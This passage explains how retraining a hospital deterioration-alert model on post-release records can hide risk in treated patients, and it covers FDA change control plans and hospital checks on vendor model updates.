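Retraining on data from after release can turn this measurement problem into a clinical one. In the example, the response prevents a third of deteriorations among flagged patients, so a group with an untreated risk of 12% deteriorates at a rate of 8%. A model retrained on those records estimates their risk at 8%, below the alert threshold of 10%, and stops flagging them. They then lose the response, and their rate returns to 12%. Everyone with an untreated risk between 10% and 15% could lose the alert in this way.

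The asthma rule in the pneumonia project had the same cause, because good treatment made dangerous cases look safe. Developers can avoid this problem by retraining on records from the silent trial or from patients whose alerts were hidden. For every prediction, the software should therefore store the model version, whether an alert appeared and what staff did. Adding treatment as an input is less reliable, because doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that may not be in the record.

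### Updates and change control plans

A vendor may have good reason to update the model, such as a new laboratory test or a change in patients. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the vendor get approval for specified changes in advance, then make them without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. Under the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the vendor should describe the planned changes, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

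This should get improvements to patients sooner, but a plan's conditions may still allow a harmful update. Suppose a plan allows yearly retraining if the AUROC does not fall. Changing the constant in the invented formula from −4 to −3 would meet that condition but set off needless alerts on every ward. The hospital should ask to see the plan and check that its tests cover calibration and alert volume.

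The contract should require advance notice of every update, a version number and the right to return to the old version. Joint Commission and CHAI also advise setting up a channel for the vendor to report changes, so the hospital knows when to make an extra check. The new version can then run silently beside the old one for a month. Only about 42 patients would deteriorate in that time, too few to detect a modest gain in sensitivity, but a doubling of alerts would quickly be clear. Clinicians can also review the patients whom only one version flags, since their care would depend on which version was in use.

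Some vendors update every customer at once and cannot keep the old version running. In that case the hospital should put the alerts into silent mode on the day of the update, return the wards to the vital-signs rule and turn the alerts back on only after the new version has passed its checks.
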